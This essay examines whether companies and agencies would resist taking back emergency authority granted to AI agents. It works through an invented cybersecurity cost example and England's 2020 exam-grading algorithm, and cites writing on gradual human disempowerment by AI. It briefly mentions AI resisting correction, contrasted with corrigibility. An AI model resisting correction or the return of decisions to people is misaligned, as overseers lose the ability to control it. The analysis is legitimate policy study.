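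Kulveit and colleagues offer no data on how often such lobbying works, but they recommend that researchers study AI's part in it. A version of their paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at a machine learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experiments. Emergencies play little part in their argument, which is that people lose influence through many separate decisions made under competitive pressure. The idea that a crisis starts the process comes from Higgs.

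Two other points in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues matter more here than its remarks on lobbying. The first is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which makes that outcome more likely. The second is that governments would want AI because, if people can control it, it does not form independent power bases as human officials do. That may be true of the software, but the company that sells it and the agency that uses it can form such power bases.

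The published replies mostly address other parts of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper and knows of no good solution. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his review disputed the claim that nobody would know what to do even if technical safety research succeeded, and pointed to corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction from people. Corrigible AI would not resist in the way Christiano describes, but a supplier or an agency still could. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* values the paper for showing how competition between organizations contributes to other dangers, such as a few people gaining too much power. The most recent reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticizes gradual scenarios as a group and points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress.

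### What would each side lose after one year, and after four?

Suppose malicious software is spreading through a country's hospitals and its power and water companies. Only a duty officer at the national cybersecurity agency can order a network isolated, meaning cut off from the internet and other networks. The officer needs about an hour to decide, but the software spreads in minutes. The government therefore issues an emergency order that lets AI agents from one supplier isolate networks on their own. The attack ends within a month, but the order has no end date.

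The agency pays the supplier $80 million a year. It would pay $30 million if the agents sent alerts and people made the decisions. Of the extra $50 million, $20 million is rent. The supplier has also bought equipment and built connections that are useless for any other work. These are worth $10 million after one year and $60 million after four.

With the agents in charge, the agency cuts its response staff from 400 before the attack to 360 after one year and 100 after four. Each staff member costs $150,000 a year.

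The agents wrongly isolate 20 networks a year, and each mistake costs $4 million in cancelled operations or lost service. Each year, a full team of people would make 5 such mistakes, but because people are slower, real attacks would do $20 million more damage.

Rollback here means that people make the decisions again, with alerts from the AI, and that the agency returns to 400 staff. After one year, hiring and training the 40 people it needs costs $4 million. After four years, the agency has to hire and train 300, and many of those who could have taught them have left, so the cost is $60 million. Attacks also do $100 million of extra damage while the new staff learn.

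| Effect of rollback over the next three years | If it happens after one year | If it happens after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 3 × $20 million + $10 million = $70 million loss | 3 × $20 million + $60 million = $120 million loss |
| Agency's budget | 3 × ($50 million − $6 million) − $4 million = $128 million gain | 3 × ($50 million − $45 million) − $60 million = $45 million loss |
| Public, including the agency's budget | $128 million + 3 × $40 million = $248 million gain | −$45 million + 3 × $40 million − $100 million = $25 million loss |

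The $40 million in the last row is the public's net gain each year. Making 15 fewer mistakes saves $60 million, but slower responses cause $20 million in damage.

The supplier would fight rollback after either one year or four. The agency's position changes much more. After one year, it would gain money from rollback if the treasury let it keep the savings, but after four years it would have to ask for more money. The public's position also changes. Rollback after four years would still pay for itself, but that would take about three and a half years, longer than many ministers stay in their posts.

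These figures assume that, without rollback, the agency would keep the staff it had at the time. If it was about to cut its staff from 360 to 100, early rollback would also give up $117 million in savings over three years. The public would still gain $131 million and the agency $11 million.

In this example, the staff cuts alone would weaken the case for rollback, even if nobody lobbied against it. By the fourth year, the supplier and the agency could both truthfully tell the legislature that switching off the agents would be dangerous.

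### Which conditions for a strong constituency would hold?

The supplier would easily meet Olson's condition for lobbying alone. Even if a campaign cost $10 million, the supplier would have $70 million to protect after one year and $120 million after four. But a very large AI company might not bother, just as Boeing had little reason to fight for SBInet.

Sunk investment gives the supplier less reason to resist than it gave many earlier contractors, because the supplier can use most of its computers and models for other customers once it stops isolating networks. The agency is more committed, because it has lost people it can't quickly replace.

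Whether the supplier and the agency expect the arrangement to be permanent depends on the emergency order. If the order had expired after a year, the supplier would have had less reason to build special equipment, and the agency would have taken a risk by dismissing staff. An order with no end date encourages both decisions, as would a series of extensions once everyone expected the next one.

The people who would gain from rollback can't easily tell who they are. Suppose the agents watch 3,000 networks, and rollback would save the networks' owners $40 million a year overall, or about $13,000 each. Fifteen owners would avoid a $4 million mistake, but none can know beforehand that it will be one of them. A hospital whose network has already been wrongly isolated knows what it lost, but ending the program would not undo the cancellation of its operations.

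Senior officials may disagree about whether to take the decisions back. Dunleavy's account suggests that some would want to, because deciding whether to cut off a hospital is important work. Others would rather leave the decision to the AI, because an official who made it would be blamed if patients came to harm. After four years, most of the officials who remain may have built their careers on managing the contract.

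The program's defenders would get limited help from voters, few of whom would know what the agents do, because an attack that never spreads makes no news. But over time hospitals would plan around the agents, and might stop paying their own security staff to work at night. The hospitals would then have a reason to defend the program even though it sometimes hurts them.

Groups that lose out under the agents could be organized from the start. Hospitals and utilities already have trade associations that could oppose the agents, and the response staff may have a union. Their opposition would probably be strongest early on. After one year only 40 jobs have gone, but the other 360 employees can expect more cuts. After four years, the 300 who left have found other work, and few would campaign to return.

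### What else would affect resistance?

Resistance would be stronger if the supplier held the performance data. Suppose the AI agents isolate 120 networks in a year and the supplier announces that it stopped 120 attacks. Twenty of the isolations were mistakes, and some of the real attacks might have failed anyway. An agency with few experts left would have trouble checking the claim, because only the supplier's records show what each agent detected. The Army after the Gulf War and NHS England both controlled the evidence in this way.

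Liability could give the supplier a reason to give up its agents' authority. The agents' mistakes cost $80 million a year, and their authority earns the supplier $20 million in rent. If the supplier had to pay for more than a quarter of the damage, it would do better to sell alerts and let people decide. Governments often weaken this incentive in emergencies. American law, for example, protected the makers of Covid-19 vaccines from most lawsuits.

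Competition among suppliers weakens their bargaining power but can still leave them all with a reason to keep the decisions with AI. Suppose three AI companies can do the work and the agency puts it out to tender every year. Each company is easy to replace, which gives the agency power over prices and contract terms. But none of them can win next year's contract if the agency takes the decisions back from AI. If the contract yields $20 million a year in rent and each company has an equal chance of winning it, each expects about $6.7 million a year. Any one of them would therefore pay for a $3 million campaign to keep the decisions with AI, and all three could support it while competing for the contract.

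Competition would also reduce the rent. If bidding brought it down to $6 million, each company would expect $2 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. They might still share the cost, especially if they feared that other agencies would copy the rollback. Inviting rival bids would therefore give more companies a reason to defend the function, though each would have less to gain. It also wouldn't restore the agency's lost skills, since 100 people can't do the work of 400 whichever company supplies the software.

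### How does AI differ from earlier emergency programs?

Shipyards and vaccine makers are only partly comparable to AI agents, because the agents would replace the officials who make decisions as well as supply something those officials use.

| Feature | Earlier programs | AI agents with emergency authority | Likely effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old way of working | Civilian factories and workers were still available in 1945 | The people who made the decisions may have left | Stronger |
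| Special investment | Large for aircraft makers and for chemical plants | Smaller, because most computers and models have other uses | Weaker |
| Jobs in many districts | The B-1 bomber had suppliers in 48 states | Few employees, though data centers may employ some local people | Weaker |
| Growth of the task | Often needed new money or a new law | A software update might let an agent do more | Stronger, because authority can grow without a vote |
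| Visibility of failure | A border camera plainly works or doesn't | Only the supplier may know why an agent acted | Stronger |

With AI, resistance might come more from agencies than from suppliers, where public choice theorists mostly expect it. An AI supplier has fewer specialized facilities to lose and fewer workers who vote, but an agency that has dismissed its experts has a serious practical reason to object to taking authority back. The cost of switching helped Palantir stay in the NHS even though doctors and managers still made the decisions.

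### England's exam-grading algorithm

The closest real test is a statistical model that graded students in England in 2020. It was given authority in an emergency, though it wasn't AI in today's sense. In March the government cancelled the summer exams because of Covid-19, including A levels, which largely decide university places. Roger Taylor, chair of the exam regulator Ofqual, later told the House of Commons Education Committee's inquiry, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), that Ofqual had advised trying socially distanced exams first. Ministers instead told Ofqual to design a system for calculating grades.

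Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains how the model worked:

1. Teachers estimated each student's grade in each subject and ranked the students in order.
2. The model predicted how many students at the school would get each grade, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams.
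3. It gave out the predicted grades in rank order and mostly ignored the teachers' estimates.
4. For groups of fewer than 15 students, where predictions were unreliable, it gave more weight to the teachers' estimates.

Suppose a teacher gave the top grade, A*, to four students in a class of 20, but the model predicted that the school would get two A*s. The students ranked third and fourth would get an A, however good their work was.

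Ofqual overruled teachers because their estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and because some schools had been more generous than others. Ofqual's board minutes (2020) from July 9 record that some of the people it consulted wanted more weight on teachers' grades, but the agency kept to its approach.

Students received their A-level results on August 13. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades and raised only 2.26 percent, Tes (2020) reported. On August 15 Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but the education secretary objected that evening. Ofqual's board met that night and decided the next day to drop the calculated grades. On August 17 Taylor (2020) apologized in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* and announced that each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.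 The UK Government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* said the system had produced too many inconsistent and unfair results.

#### Why did it end so quickly?

One possible explanation is that the losers could see exactly what they had lost. According to HEPI, a higher education think tank, people had warned of large numbers of downgrades since June, and the Guardian reported on August 7 that nearly 40 percent of A-level grades would fall. Ministers and Ofqual still gave up the model only after individual students had opened their results and found that they might lose a university place. This fits Fernandez and Rodrik's argument, because before August 13 no student could be sure of being among the losers. Unlike the hospital in the invented case, the students could also get back what they had lost.

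Another possible explanation is that no company stood to lose much. Ofqual designed the model with outside experts' help, and the four exam boards that ran it would have issued grades either way. Ireland allows a rough comparison because it had a commercial supplier. Polymetrika helped develop and run the Irish grading model, and the government extended its contract, according to a statement to the Oireachtas (2020), Ireland's parliament. The Irish Government's *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) says one of three coding errors found after the results came out was in a line Polymetrika had written. The government corrected the errors, raising 6,870 results for 6,100 students, but did not withdraw the model.

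Polymetrika's lobbying is very unlikely to be the reason, since the roughly €163,000 that The Journal reported it had received would hardly pay for a campaign. Ireland had also seen what happened in England and removed schools' past results from its model, which lowered only about 17 percent of teachers' grades. The following year, students could choose written exams, calculated grades or both, according to the OECD's *Implementation of Ireland's Leaving Certificate*, which describes both years' arrangements as temporary.

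Other cancelled systems suggest that neither explanation is enough. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments cancelled, paused or banned, 31 of them after they were in use. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions, criticism or protest by civil society groups to 26, and legal action to 19, with some decisions counted under several causes. The list includes PredPol, a commercial system for predicting crime that the Los Angeles police stopped using in 2020, so having a commercial supplier does not always save a system. Australia's "Robodebt" system, which wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money for welfare benefits, is also on the list. The government kept using it from 2016 to 2019, even though its victims knew what they had lost.

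The Australian victims received their demands at different times, and each had to prove the government wrong. English students all got their grades on the same morning, when universities were about to fill their places. Teachers in England had also already submitted more than 5 million grades, so Ofqual could return the decision to them in a weekend without hiring or training anyone. Having that alternative ready probably mattered as much as the protests, and the agency in the invented case would not have one after four years.

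The exam model is a weak test of the hypothesis because it was meant to be used for only one summer. Nobody had bought equipment for it, cut staff because of it or expected years of income from it. But it shows that an agency can believe in an automated system and still give it up within days.

### When should an AI system keep its authority?

A government might keep an AI system because it works, and the companies that supply it would be pleased then too. In the invented case, whether the agents should keep their authority depends mostly on how much extra damage attacks would do if people made the decisions, which the example assumed was $20 million a year. Once the agency was back at full strength, returning authority to people would save $5 million a year in its budget and $60 million a year in mistakes. If slower decisions let attacks do more than $65 million of extra damage a year, the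 agents should keep their authority, even before counting the cost of rebuilding the team.

A supplier and a critic could therefore agree on every other figure and still disagree about rollback. The agency could measure the damage independently by letting people decide for some networks, chosen at random, and staging simulated attacks on both these networks and those where the AI still decides. It would need to do this while it still had enough experienced people to make the comparison fair.

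England may have given up a model that was better than what replaced it. Taylor told MPs that standardizing the grades had reduced the advantage of private schools. The committee's chair replied with figures showing that, at grade C and above, the model had lowered poorer students' grades more often than richer students'. Ofqual answered that the final grades mattered more, and that the gaps between groups were close to those of earlier years. Both sets of figures could be right if teachers had graded poorer students more generously.

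Public confidence and accountability also matter, alongside accuracy. The law required Ofqual's grades to be valid and to command public confidence, and Taylor said the basic mistake was to believe the public would ever accept them. People may reasonably want a doctor or an official to be answerable for cutting off a hospital, even if an AI would do it slightly better. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* raised the opposite concern, that public bodies had become less willing to use models that might help because they feared another backlash.

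### What would count for or against the hypothesis?

A good test would be for the legislature to propose a compromise in which the AI agents could still isolate a network at once, but the isolation would end after 30 minutes unless a person confirmed it. This would keep most of the benefit of speed and return the final decision to people. A supplier or agency that cared only about stopping attacks should be willing to discuss it. If either fought the compromise without evidence that it would make hospitals less safe, that would support the hypothesis.

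Several other observations would support it:

- Rival AI companies join the current supplier in opposing a return to human decisions, while competing for its contract.
- The agency gives new reasons for keeping the agents as the original threat fades, and won't let outsiders see the performance data.
- Agencies that pay for each decision resist rollback more than agencies that pay a flat fee, even though their systems work equally well.

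The hypothesis would be weaker if suppliers regularly asked for humans to approve the AI's decisions because this limited their own liability, or if agencies took decisions back from AI on schedule even after cutting staff. It would also be weaker if systems with rich suppliers ended as often as similar systems that agencies built themselves. If agencies kept the systems that did well in independent tests and dropped the others, performance would explain the outcome better than lobbying.

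Some observations would be weak evidence either way about whether suppliers and agencies resist. A supplier will almost always praise its own product, and an agency with too few staff will warn about rollback whether or not anyone has lobbied it. A quick reversal after a scandal would mostly show that the scandal was serious.

Nobody could make most of these comparisons now. Redden and colleagues studied only systems that governments had stopped or banned, so their 61 cases can't show how many others survived. They recommend that governments publish registers of the automated systems they use. To help answer this question, a register would also need to record which systems began in an emergency, who can overrule them, and how many people could still do the work without them.
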